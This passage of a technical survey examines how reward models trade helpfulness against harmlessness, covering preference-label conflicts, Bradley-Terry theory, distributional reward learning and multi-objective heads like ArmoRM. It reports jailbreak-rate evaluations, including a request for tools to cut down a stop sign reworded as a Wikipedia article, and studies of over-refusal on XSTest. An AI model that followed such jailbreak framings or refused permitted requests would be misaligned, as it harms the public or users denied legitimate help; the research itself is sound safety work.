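Elhassan and colleagues fitted separate statistical models to three groups of features to find out what drove the clinicians' choices. Each model predicted which answer a clinician would prefer. The researchers measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and approaches 1 for near-perfect prediction. The model based on accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.551. The model based on length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call the surface signal, reached 0.588. The model based on signs of refusal or of advice to seek further care reached only 0.0002. The researchers rescaled these values to add up to 100% and reported a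 share of 51.6% for surface features and 48.3% for safety (accuracy and harmlessness).

Those shares overlap heavily. A model with all the features reached 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate values, 1.139. Adding everything else to the safety scores raised the fit by 0.180, and adding everything else to the surface features raised it by 0.143. Each group explains most of what the other explains. Calling completeness a "surface" feature is also questionable in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

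Length remains a concern because winning answers were systematically longer, and long answers failed on harmlessness in 49.7% of ratings, compared with 22.6% for short ones. Both rates are hard to reconcile with the study's table of models, where no model fails more than 18.0% of the time, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

As a remedy, the researchers flipped the label whenever a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy. When they recalculated the ranking of the models, several of the more cautious ones moved up. Going by the contradiction rates for the two criteria, this changes between 4% and about 6% of the labels. It doesn't address the 42% of pairs in which the answers tie on harmlessness.

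When the two criteria favor different responses, the rule also reverses the clinician's choice, whatever it was. Suppose A is less harmful and B is more accurate. The rule switches the label to B if the clinician prefers A, because B is more accurate, and to A if the clinician prefers B, because A is less harmful. A difference of one point on a five-point scale is enough to trigger the switch.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a more restrained version, the "safe-first" rule, as a simple baseline. The rule needs a helpfulness label, a harmlessness label and a yes/no safety mark for every answer. It uses the helpfulness label if both answers are harmless, and the harmlessness label if only one is. The rule therefore compares two harmless cake recipes only on helpfulness, but its results depend heavily on where annotators draw the line between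 harmless and harmful.

### Conflicts in data with two labels

Ji and colleagues collected two separate labels for each pair in PKU-SafeRLHF, so conflicts can be counted without a scorer. The conflict rate is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer differs between the two labels. The raw count can include pairs whose labels differ only by mistake.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier project with the same two-label scheme, gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Its crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons. If every pair has a correct answer on each axis, all pairs are equally difficult and workers make mistakes independently, these rates imply that a worker gets helpfulness right about 81% of the time and safety about 79%. Under the same assumptions, one worker's helpfulness label and another's safety label would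 differ on about 32% of pairs even if the more helpful answer were always the safer one.

The assumptions are crude, and the two labels may match more often when a single worker gives both. But a 30% conflict rate in data of this quality would not prove that helpfulness and safety conflict. It would help to have several annotators label each pair and to count only the conflicts most of them agree on. Another option would be to use the safety marks on individual answers to find pairs in which the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe.

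*Safe RLHF* also measured agreement when workers gave one overall preference. It fell to 61.65%, below the rate for either separate question. This could happen if workers weigh helpfulness and safety differently, since two workers can see the same qualities in both answers and still prefer different ones. If so, some of the apparent noise in single-label datasets is disagreement about the trade-off.

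### Audits of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has no pairs with both labels, so nobody can count conflicts in it directly. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the dataset's conversations by hand and with automated tools. They found large gaps in coverage, quality problems and what they call "conceptualization failures". In their experiments with models trained on the dataset, its effect on safety also differed between demographic groups. Some of these effects may have spread widely, and they also analyzed the 100 most influential papers that cite the dataset.

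The harmless half of HH-RLHF has a further limitation. Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two answers, so the "chosen" answer is only the less harmful one, and it may be evasive or still somewhat harmful. Bai and colleagues recognized this and wrote that they hoped to collect data in which workers choose the best possible response, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful instead of just refusing. A safety scorer trained on HH-RLHF would learn more about what to avoid than about what a good answer to a dangerous question looks like.

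Both findings matter to anyone who uses HH-RLHF to judge another dataset. A scorer trained on it could have the same gaps, so a low agreement rate might reflect faults in HH-RLHF. An audit can also extend to the reward models trained on the labels. *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, proposes metrics for this, including "feature imprint" and "alignment resistance".

### A procedure for auditing preference labels

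The weaknesses of the UltraFeedback test suggest how to design a better one. The first step is to find pairs where safety is at stake. An auditor can run a classifier over the prompts and answers, for example one using BeaverTails' 14 categories of harm, and keep the pairs in which it flags at least one answer. The selection must not depend on which answer is labeled as chosen. If a tenth of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 binarized pairs qualify, the auditor will have about 6,400, many more than the audit needs.

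The test benefits from a control group of pairs that raise no safety question, such as recipes or grammar exercises. A sound safety scorer should agree with the labels on about half of these. If it agrees on only 45%, it is responding to something other than safety, and the main result is suspect. The scorer should also agree with human rankings on pairs that people have already ranked for harmlessness.

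The audit needs a separate category for ties, so that it can report how often the chosen answer is safer than the rejected one, equally safe, or less safe. Ties occur naturally with a graded rubric, but with a reward model the auditor has to set a threshold below which a difference in score counts as a tie. One way to set it is to paraphrase a few hundred answers without changing their content and measure how much their scores change.

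To control for length, the auditor can compare only answers of similar length, say within 10% of each other. This discards a lot of data and may remove most refusals. The auditor can instead calculate the agreement rate separately for pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, then average the two rates with equal weight. In the earlier example of the scorer that favors short answers, the rates are 38% and 62%, which average to 50%, so the apparent inversion disappears.

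With only one safety scorer, its quirks can't be distinguished from properties of the labels. A second scorer should have different training data and preferably a different base model. If the first is a head trained on BeaverTails, a head trained on PKU-SafeRLHF would be a poor second scorer, because the same group produced both datasets. A language model that follows a written safety rubric would be better. Pairs where both scorers disagree with the label are the strongest candidates for real inversions.

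People should then check a sample that includes some of the pairs on which the scorers disagree. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that current language models can't reliably replace human safety raters, although they can help decide which items people should look at first. About 10% of the items in the datasets they studied were culturally sensitive, meaning that a group of raters without adequate cultural representation would probably misclassify them as safe. The people who check the sample should therefore come from more than one cultural background.

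Every rate should come with an interval. For a rate a measured on n pairs, the usual approximation is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

For a rate near 50%, the formula gives a margin of about 4.4 percentage points on either side with 500 pairs, 3.1 with 1,000 and 2.2 with 2,000. It assumes the pairs are independent. If a dataset includes all six pairs from four answers to the same prompt, one bad answer can affect three of them, so the auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs.

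Finally, someone has to read the inverted pairs. If the chosen answer gives instructions for making a poison, the pair needs a new label. If the rejected answer is a needless refusal, the label is probably right and the rubric too strict. If the only safety difference is a missing warning about a hot cake tin, it hardly matters which answer is preferred.

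## What a single reward score learns from conflicting criteria

Anthropic's crowdworkers judged some HH-RLHF conversations on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Developers often train one reward model on both sets, but its input includes only the conversation and the answer, not the criterion the crowdworker used. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a preference label but is absent from the reward model's input, including the criterion and who the annotator was.

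When one fixed formula produces every label, as with the mean of UltraFeedback's four ratings, the labels follow a single ranking. One score can reproduce that ranking, including any inversions caused by the formula's weights. Labels made under different criteria can contradict each other, in which case no single score fits them all. Training still produces a compromise, which can be derived for the Bradley-Terry loss.

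### Bradley-Terry training and the Borda count

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the dataset has three answers. C complies fully and is harmful, P gives safe but partial help, and R refuses. Annotators judge 60% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness. The table lists invented utilities, which are numbers for how good each answer is by each criterion.

| Answer | Helpfulness (60%) | Harmlessness (40%) | Average utility | Borda count |
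| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, harmful compliance | 3 | −10 | −2.2 | 0.57 |
| P, partial safe help | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| R, refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

Helpfulness ranks the answers C, P, R from best to worst, and harmlessness ranks them in the opposite order. The more helpful answer in each pair therefore wins 60% of comparisons.

An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to an answer drawn at random from the set, counting a comparison with itself as one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by this number. In the example, this training would rank the harmful answer, C, first (C, P, R), while average utility ranks it last (P, R, C).

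The proof starts from the point where the loss is lowest. Its derivative with respect to each score is zero there, which means that for every answer a

sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over the other answers b = sum of p(a, b) over the other answers b

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer a to b. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. Raising r(a) raises the left side, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for C, 0 for P and −0.27 for R. They predict that C beats P 57% of the time and R 63% of the time. Both figures are slightly wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 1.2 wins.

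Policy training can magnify these small gaps, as it did with the two answers about poisons. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the three answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer about 93% of the time.

### What comparisons leave out

An annotator who judges harmlessness prefers P to C whether C is a little harmful or catastrophic. Changing the −10 in the table to −1 or −1,000 would therefore leave every label, and so the trained scores, unchanged. But C's average utility would be 1.4 at −1, the highest of the three, and −398.2 at −1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of the averages, even with unlimited data.

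The Borda count loses information because it effectively replaces each utility with the answer's percentile under that criterion and then averages the percentiles. Ranking first on helpfulness raises C's score and ranking last on harmlessness lowers it, but last place lowers it by the same amount however harmful the answer is.

Compromise answers do badly under this rule when two criteria rank everything in opposite orders. In the example, C comes first if most comparisons concern helpfulness and R comes first if most concern harmlessness, so P comes second whatever the mixture. But P has the highest average utility when between a third and about 91% of comparisons concern helpfulness.

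The same thing can happen when the conflict is between people rather than criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The students who need the grant lose a lot if the chatbot stops mentioning it, but they are a minority, and a comparison can't show how much they lose.

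If the dataset contained utilities, a model trained to predict them by least-squares regression would learn the average utility of each answer. That would solve the problem in the table, but only because the table puts help and harm on a common scale. Someone has to decide that the harm counts as −10 when full help counts as 3. A 1-to-5 rating scale also limits how much lower a catastrophic answer can score than a dull one. Averaging gives great influence to whoever reports the most extreme values, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous.

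The Borda count and the average often produce the same ranking. Under mild conditions, they do so if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. In the example, hidden context affects the answers differently, since changing the criterion moves C by 13 points, P by 2 and R by 1.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. For 60% of annotators, X has a utility of 10, and for the rest it has 0. Y has a utility of 3 for 90% of annotators and 1 for the rest, while Z has a utility of 2 for everyone. X beats Y 60% of the time and has more than twice its average utility. But Y beats Z 90% of the time and X beats Z only 60%, so Y has the higher Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57. Without Z, X would come first. The choice of models that supply the weaker answers can therefore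 affect which of two better answers a reward model prefers.

These results assume unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. None of these assumptions holds in practice, so the theorem is best read as describing the direction in which training pushes the scores.

### The HH-RLHF experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on models that are now old. They trained three versions of Llama 2 7B as reward models on HH-RLHF, one with helpfulness labels, one with harmlessness labels and one with both. They then used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with two answers from ChatGPT and Claude, one safe and one harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

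| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 47 of the 187 prompts, compared with 7 for the harmlessness model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer, so it couldn't have replaced the combined model.

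The researchers had to alter the dataset to get this result. Prompts in the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF differ so much that models trained on the original labels learned to infer the criterion from the prompt and apply it. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The 25.1% therefore applies to a dataset in which the prompt gives no clue to the criterion, unlike HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it.

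Two other features of the design may have widened the gap between 3.7% and 25.1%. All three models trained for about the same number of steps, so the harmlessness model trained on each of its comparisons twice, while the combined model trained on each of its comparisons once. GPT-3.5's labels were also noisy. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs only 63% of the time, about as often as those of Anthropic's researchers had.

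Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. But they measured only the reward model's rankings and did not train a chatbot with it.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

A developer who knows which criterion produced each label can train a separate head or model for each criterion. For datasets that don't record the criterion, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that does well on some criteria and badly on others should get a wide range, and one that does about equally well on all of them should get a narrow range.

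One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and treats the possible scores as normally distributed. Its loss is

loss = −log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction inside Φ shrinks when either answer has a large standard deviation, so the model can account for contradictory labels by widening a distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores and doesn't assume any particular shape.

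Wide distributions can be a sign that a dataset mixes criteria. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. For the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two together. The values for the categorical version were lower but followed the same order. A developer could run this check on a dataset without knowing how its annotators decided.

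To choose cautiously between answers, the researchers replaced the mean with the 0.01 quantile, the score an answer would fall below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one test case, the user asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its distribution is so much wider that the safe answer has the higher 0.01 quantile.

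| Method, trained on both kinds of label | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical score nearly halves the jailbreak rate of the ordinary model but lowers helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. The improvement comes entirely from ranking answers by a quantile, since both versions do worse than the ordinary model when they rank by the mean.

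This kind of caution can't recover how large the harm is, because the method still learns from comparisons. It may even penalize the wrong answer. With only C, P and R from the earlier example, a normal model that gives C a wide distribution fits the labels exactly as well as a mirror-image model that gives R a wide one. The quantile ranks C last under the first model and R last under the second. In a large dataset, other answers and prompts can break the tie, and on the jailbreak prompts they seem to have broken it mostly in favor of safety. That could change on data where people disagree more about refusals than about compliance.

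Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate distribution for each answer does not record which judgements belong together. Two answers may have equally wide distributions because the same group dislikes both, or because each offends a different group. Their method keeps a set of reward functions. It shuffles the labeled pairs and goes through them in order, dropping the functions that rank each pair incorrectly unless that would drop all that remain. The last function left goes into the next set, and new shuffles select other functions that satisfy different combinations of labels. The method then randomly varies the selected functions and repeats the process.

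On the jailbreak test, using the average score across the set gave a rate of 17.6%, and using the 10th percentile gave 15.0%. Both are better than the ordinary model's rate, but neither beats 13.4%. With 187 prompts, the difference between 15.0% and 13.4% is three prompts. The method's practical advantage is that it adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model, which takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

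### How a reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Under the Borda count, if every criterion favors answer A over answer B, A gets the higher score, because A beats each other answer at least as often as B does. This guarantee requires a model that can set each answer's score independently. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee can then fail.

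The theorem assumes that each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and that the reward and each rater's preferences both come from weighted sums of those features. Under these assumptions, a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can rank answer B above answer A even though every rater prefers A. The result also holds for many other convex losses, so changing the loss function is not an easy fix.

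The earlier example fits the geometry of their proof. Suppose the two features are dangerous detail and polite explanation, both measured relative to the refusal R. C has the values (2, 1), P has (1, 1) and R has (0, 0). Let helpfulness be the sum of the two features and harmlessness be the negative of the first. These criteria rank the three answers as before, and the 60/40 mixture again produces equal gaps of about 0.27 between adjacent scores. The only weights that give those gaps are about 0.27 for dangerous detail and 0 for polite explanation.

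A new refusal with the values (−0.1, 0.2) has slightly less dangerous detail than R and a better explanation. It scores 0.1 higher than R on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But its reward is −0.027 and R's is 0, so the model ranks R higher even though R is worse on both criteria. This happens because the disputed comparisons gave dangerous detail a positive weight and explanation a weight of zero.

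This new refusal was not in the training data. Ge and colleagues prove that the reversal can happen even when the unanimous pair is in the data. In their construction, the two answers in that pair are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. The disputed answers are far apart and largely determine the weights.

Assuming fixed features is reasonable for a linear output layer on a frozen network, but less so when training also changes the network underneath, as it does for many reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that extra flexibility doesn't guarantee that a model will fit the disputed pairs and the unanimous pair together. They treat each criterion, such as helpfulness, as a voter. The reversal can still occur if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with suitably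 limited weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. They suspect the same is true of transformers but have not proved it.

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison as a vector, the difference between the two answers' features. If these vectors have equal lengths and their directions are evenly spread, a linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference, as long as at least two voters differ. Evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths vary with direction. A developer could equalize the lengths by rescaling, but might need to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to spread the directions evenly. In real data the directions are probably far from evenly spread, since some kinds of difference between answers are much more common than others.

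Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the data unchanged and add a small adjustment to each answer's linear reward. If the adjustments are large enough, the rewards can respect every unanimous preference, and every majority preference too unless the majorities form a cycle. The adjustments don't help with answers outside the training data, so the researchers also fit a linear reward that violates as few of these preferences as it can. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry reward, counting unanimous and majority preferences together. The proofs show that a unanimous preference can be reversed, but showing how often this happens in practice would require a separate count.

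### Helpfulness and harmlessness in fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for interference between helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF with its original labels. They trained a helpful, a harmless and a mixed reward model from each of six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Repeating this with three random seeds gave fifty-four reward models. They tested how often each kind ranked the right answer first.

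| Test | Harmless | Helpful | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, adversarial neighbor | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

The summary measure is behavioral retention, the share of test items judged correctly by the helpful or the harmless model that the mixed model also gets right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. It was as high as 0.96 on the hard version of AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary instruction-following, and only 0.24 on LLMBar's "adversarial neighbor" items, where the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

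These averages may overstate the loss. On a test with two answers per item, a model that guessed would retain about half of what the other models got right. Guessing would retain less on the many tests that offer more than two answers, but 0.57 is still hard to judge without a baseline. A useful baseline would be the retention between two helpful models trained with different seeds.

The measure also treats a correct answer as evidence of skill even if the model chose it for a bad reason. The harmless model scores 74.3% on LLMBar, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. But the same model picks the right answer on only 17.8% of easy AlpacaEval items, far below chance. It may favor plainer or less forthcoming answers, which happen to be right on LLMBar. If so, the mixed model may have lost only that bias.

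The mixed model does better on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusals. The harmless model scores refusals higher for nearly every request and the helpful model scores answers higher for nearly every request, so each averages about 52% across the two XSTest rows. The mixed model averages 75%, but it scores the refusal higher for only 41.6% of dangerous requests. Pooling the labels therefore seems to have taught these models some ability to tell safe requests from dangerous ones, but too little for the dangerous requests, which matter most.

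Even when the mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the single-criterion models. Bradley-Terry training would produce this pattern whenever labels conflict, because a 60% preference corresponds to a smaller gap between scores than a 90% preference.

The researchers also identified the 10% of neurons in each model with the highest average activation on that model's own type of data. The sets from the helpful and harmless models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets drawn from the same layers overlapped by 30%. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons found in only one of the sets lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

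Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether shared neurons represent something useful to both criteria, such as what the user is asking for. They copied these neurons' activations from the helpful model into the mixed one, did the same with the harmless model's activations, and compared the effects. Each test scored +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the changes moved accuracy in opposite directions more often than the same one, with an average score of −0.50, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for randomly chosen neurons.

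The harmlessness result supports their view that the two criteria compete for the same neurons, although it covers only eight tests. The helpfulness result is too close to zero to be much evidence either way. The switching-off experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neurons that are highly active in both models may be important for processing any text. Removing them would then hurt accuracy whether or not the criteria conflict. A fairer test would compare this with the effect of removing other neurons that are just as active.

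### When one score can learn safety

The harmful answer, C, comes first in the three-answer example because annotators ignore harm in 60% of the comparisons. If every annotator instead considered both criteria and took 10 points off a harmful answer, C would be worth −7 even to someone who cares mainly about helpfulness. Everyone would prefer P and R to C, so Bradley-Terry training would put C last.

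In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) prove a general form of this result for agents that act in a sequence of steps. They assume that users may have different goals but all subtract the same penalty for an unsafe action. If that penalty is more than twice the largest total that any user's other goals could contribute over the sequence, every user prefers any safe sequence to any unsafe one. A single reward learned from unlimited comparisons then also scores every safe sequence above every unsafe one, without anyone labeling safety separately.

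The condition is met only if all raters agree on what is unsafe and put safety above everything else. Lin and Brown also found that randomly flipping labels made their agents less safe. Clinicians who chose the better of two medical answers seldom contradicted their own harmlessness scores, which suggests that people may come close to such agreement in some fields. HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels are less likely to meet the condition, because Anthropic asked the crowdworkers who produced them to choose the more helpful and honest answer.

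Even when a single reward score learns the shared safety rule, it also favors the preferences of whichever group supplied the most labels. Lin and Brown prove that a large enough group can make the learned reward match its entire ranking. The share that guarantees this can be as high as 99% for a hundred sequences, but their experiments show distortion at much smaller shares. In simulated control tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still scored safe behavior above unsafe behavior, but it overvalued what the majority wanted.

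This becomes a problem when a developer adds the learned reward to the reward for a new task. The agent ignored safety when the learned reward had too little weight, and pursued the majority's goals instead of the new one when it had too much. Lin and Brown instead learn a range of behaviors that the crowd approves of and let the agent combine only those. In their control tasks, this method kept unsafe behavior to 2% or 3% of the level of an agent that pursued the task reward alone.

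They also tried a simple language task, with one question and three categories of answer, each in a safe and a harmful version. Their method chose no harmful answers, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a model that ignored safety. All these experiments used simulated preferences, so the results don't show how far real raters share a safety rule.

A single score can also work with conflicting criteria if it is clear from the prompt which one applies, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found with the original HH-RLHF labels. If annotators always judge requests for poison on harmlessness and requests for recipes on helpfulness, the labels for any one prompt are consistent and the criterion is no longer hidden. The mixed models' results on XSTest may be an example.

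The prompt is a reliable clue to which criterion applies only if the model reads it correctly, and jailbreak prompts are written to make the model misread them. A request for tools to cut down a stop sign is fairly easy to recognize as asking for help with a crime. When the user asks for the same information as a Wikipedia article, the request looks more like the writing tasks that annotators judge on helpfulness, and by that criterion the harmful answer is better.

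## Training a reward model with a separate score for each objective

If a dataset records the criterion behind each judgement, a developer can train a multi-objective reward model, which outputs a separate score for each axis. A well-documented example is ArmoRM, whose safety head was the scorer in the UltraFeedback test. Wang and colleagues first trained it to produce the separate scores, then trained the gating network that weights them.

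### ArmoRM's nineteen heads

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM from the Llama-3 8B reward model in *RLHF Workflow*, trained on ordinary preference labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. They removed its output layer and kept the rest of the network, the backbone. For any prompt and answer, the backbone produces a long list of numbers, called features, at the last token. Each of the 19 heads in the new output layer computes a weighted sum of these features.

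The team froze the backbone and trained only the weights in the new layer, which took very little compute. They ran every example through the backbone once, saved the features, and fitted those weights by ordinary linear regression without a graphics processor.

The ratings came from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset of programming answers, supplied ratings for five heads each. Four other datasets supplied ratings for one head each, and the eighth, on mathematics, shared UltraFeedback's instruction-following head. Only one of the 19 heads scores safety, and it was trained on 30,000 BeaverTails examples with yes/no labels, about 5% of the total.

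Because the datasets use different scales, Wang and colleagues rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1. A 3 on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4 becomes 0.75, and BeaverTails' "safe" and "unsafe" become 1 and 0. They kept similar axes separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and in UltraFeedback, because the raters and rubrics differed. About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Each head therefore predicts the ratings that one kind of rater would give under one rubric.

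Most ratings are missing, since a HelpSteer answer has only five of the 19. The loss skips the gaps:

loss = sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² over the ratings that exist

The table shows the calculation for three invented examples and four of the heads. Each cell gives the actual rating, with the prediction in parentheses.

| Source of example | HelpSteer helpfulness | HelpSteer verbosity | UltraFeedback honesty | BeaverTails safety | Loss |
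| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 0.75 (0.65) | 0.50 (0.70) | none (0.60) | none (0.90) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| UltraFeedback | none (0.70) | none (0.40) | 1.00 (0.80) | none (0.85) | 0.04 |
| BeaverTails | none (0.80) | none (0.60) | none (0.50) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.09 |

The total is 0.18. If the developers had filled the gaps with zeros, the last row alone would have added another 1.25. Training would then have lowered the predicted helpfulness of a dangerous answer only because nobody had rated its helpfulness.

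With a frozen backbone, this loss splits into 19 independent regressions, because each head has its own weights and ratings. The safety head is trained only on BeaverTails, so the other 555,000 examples have no effect on it. This protects it from interference, but also means that its score for a cake recipe is an extrapolation from BeaverTails.

Because the labels are yes/no, the safety head's score also doesn't measure how severe a harm would be. Squared error is lowest when a prediction equals the average label of similar answers, so the head estimates how likely an answer is to be labeled safe. A low score can therefore mean that an answer is clearly unsafe, but a mild insult and a recipe for poison have the same target, 0, if annotators marked both unsafe.

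ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. On the safety section, ArmoRM scored 92.2 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 87.8. ArmoRM's gating network was trained on about a million preference pairs, including HH-RLHF and part of PKU-SafeRLHF, so these results don't show how much the separate heads contributed.

### Separate models or a shared backbone

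A developer could instead train a complete reward model for each axis. Training one would have no effect on the others, and the developer could replace the safety model without rechecking the helpfulness model. The main drawback is the extra computation, because every answer has to pass through every model. Heads on a shared backbone need only one pass. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions on effort, evidence and grounding, puts a small head for each criterion on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model. The heads need only about 300 megabytes of graphics memory.

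Sharing a backbone is riskier when training also changes it, because the axes may then compete for the same parts of the network, as Tanwar and Atanasova's work on shared neurons suggests. The heads can still be useful despite this competition. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained a language model with separate output heads on a shared backbone. When helpfulness and honesty conflicted, each of those two heads still gave the best answers on its own objective. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because those heads write answers instead of scoring them.

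### Ratings or comparisons

Each head can learn from ratings, as ArmoRM's heads do, or from comparisons on its own axis. With comparisons, the developer applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each axis separately, for example to the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Ratings have an advantage for safety because they can mark both answers as unsafe, while a comparison only identifies the less harmful one. But comparisons can capture finer differences. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, found that annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

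Annotators first gave each answer HelpSteer2's five ratings, then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

They then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in several ways. One of them, the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 to 3:

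loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A "much better" pair therefore counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. The margin version instead subtracts m from the score difference, just as UltraRM's loss subtracts the gap between the two responses' ratings.

| Training method | RewardBench overall | Safety section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression on five axes | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 94.6 |
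| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 | 94.3 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance on a benchmark of 2,985 items. The researchers conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the annotations, including the strength of each preference. Combining the two methods worked best, and extrapolating the change in weights from the regression model to the combined model raised the score to 94.1. NVIDIA's later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled loss and also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score.

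This comparison can't show which format is better for a safety head, because the preferences were overall verdicts, not comparisons on each axis, and the dataset excludes unsafe content. The high safety scores must come largely from what Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had already learned. Without this training, it scored 82.8 on the safety section when prompted to judge the answers itself.

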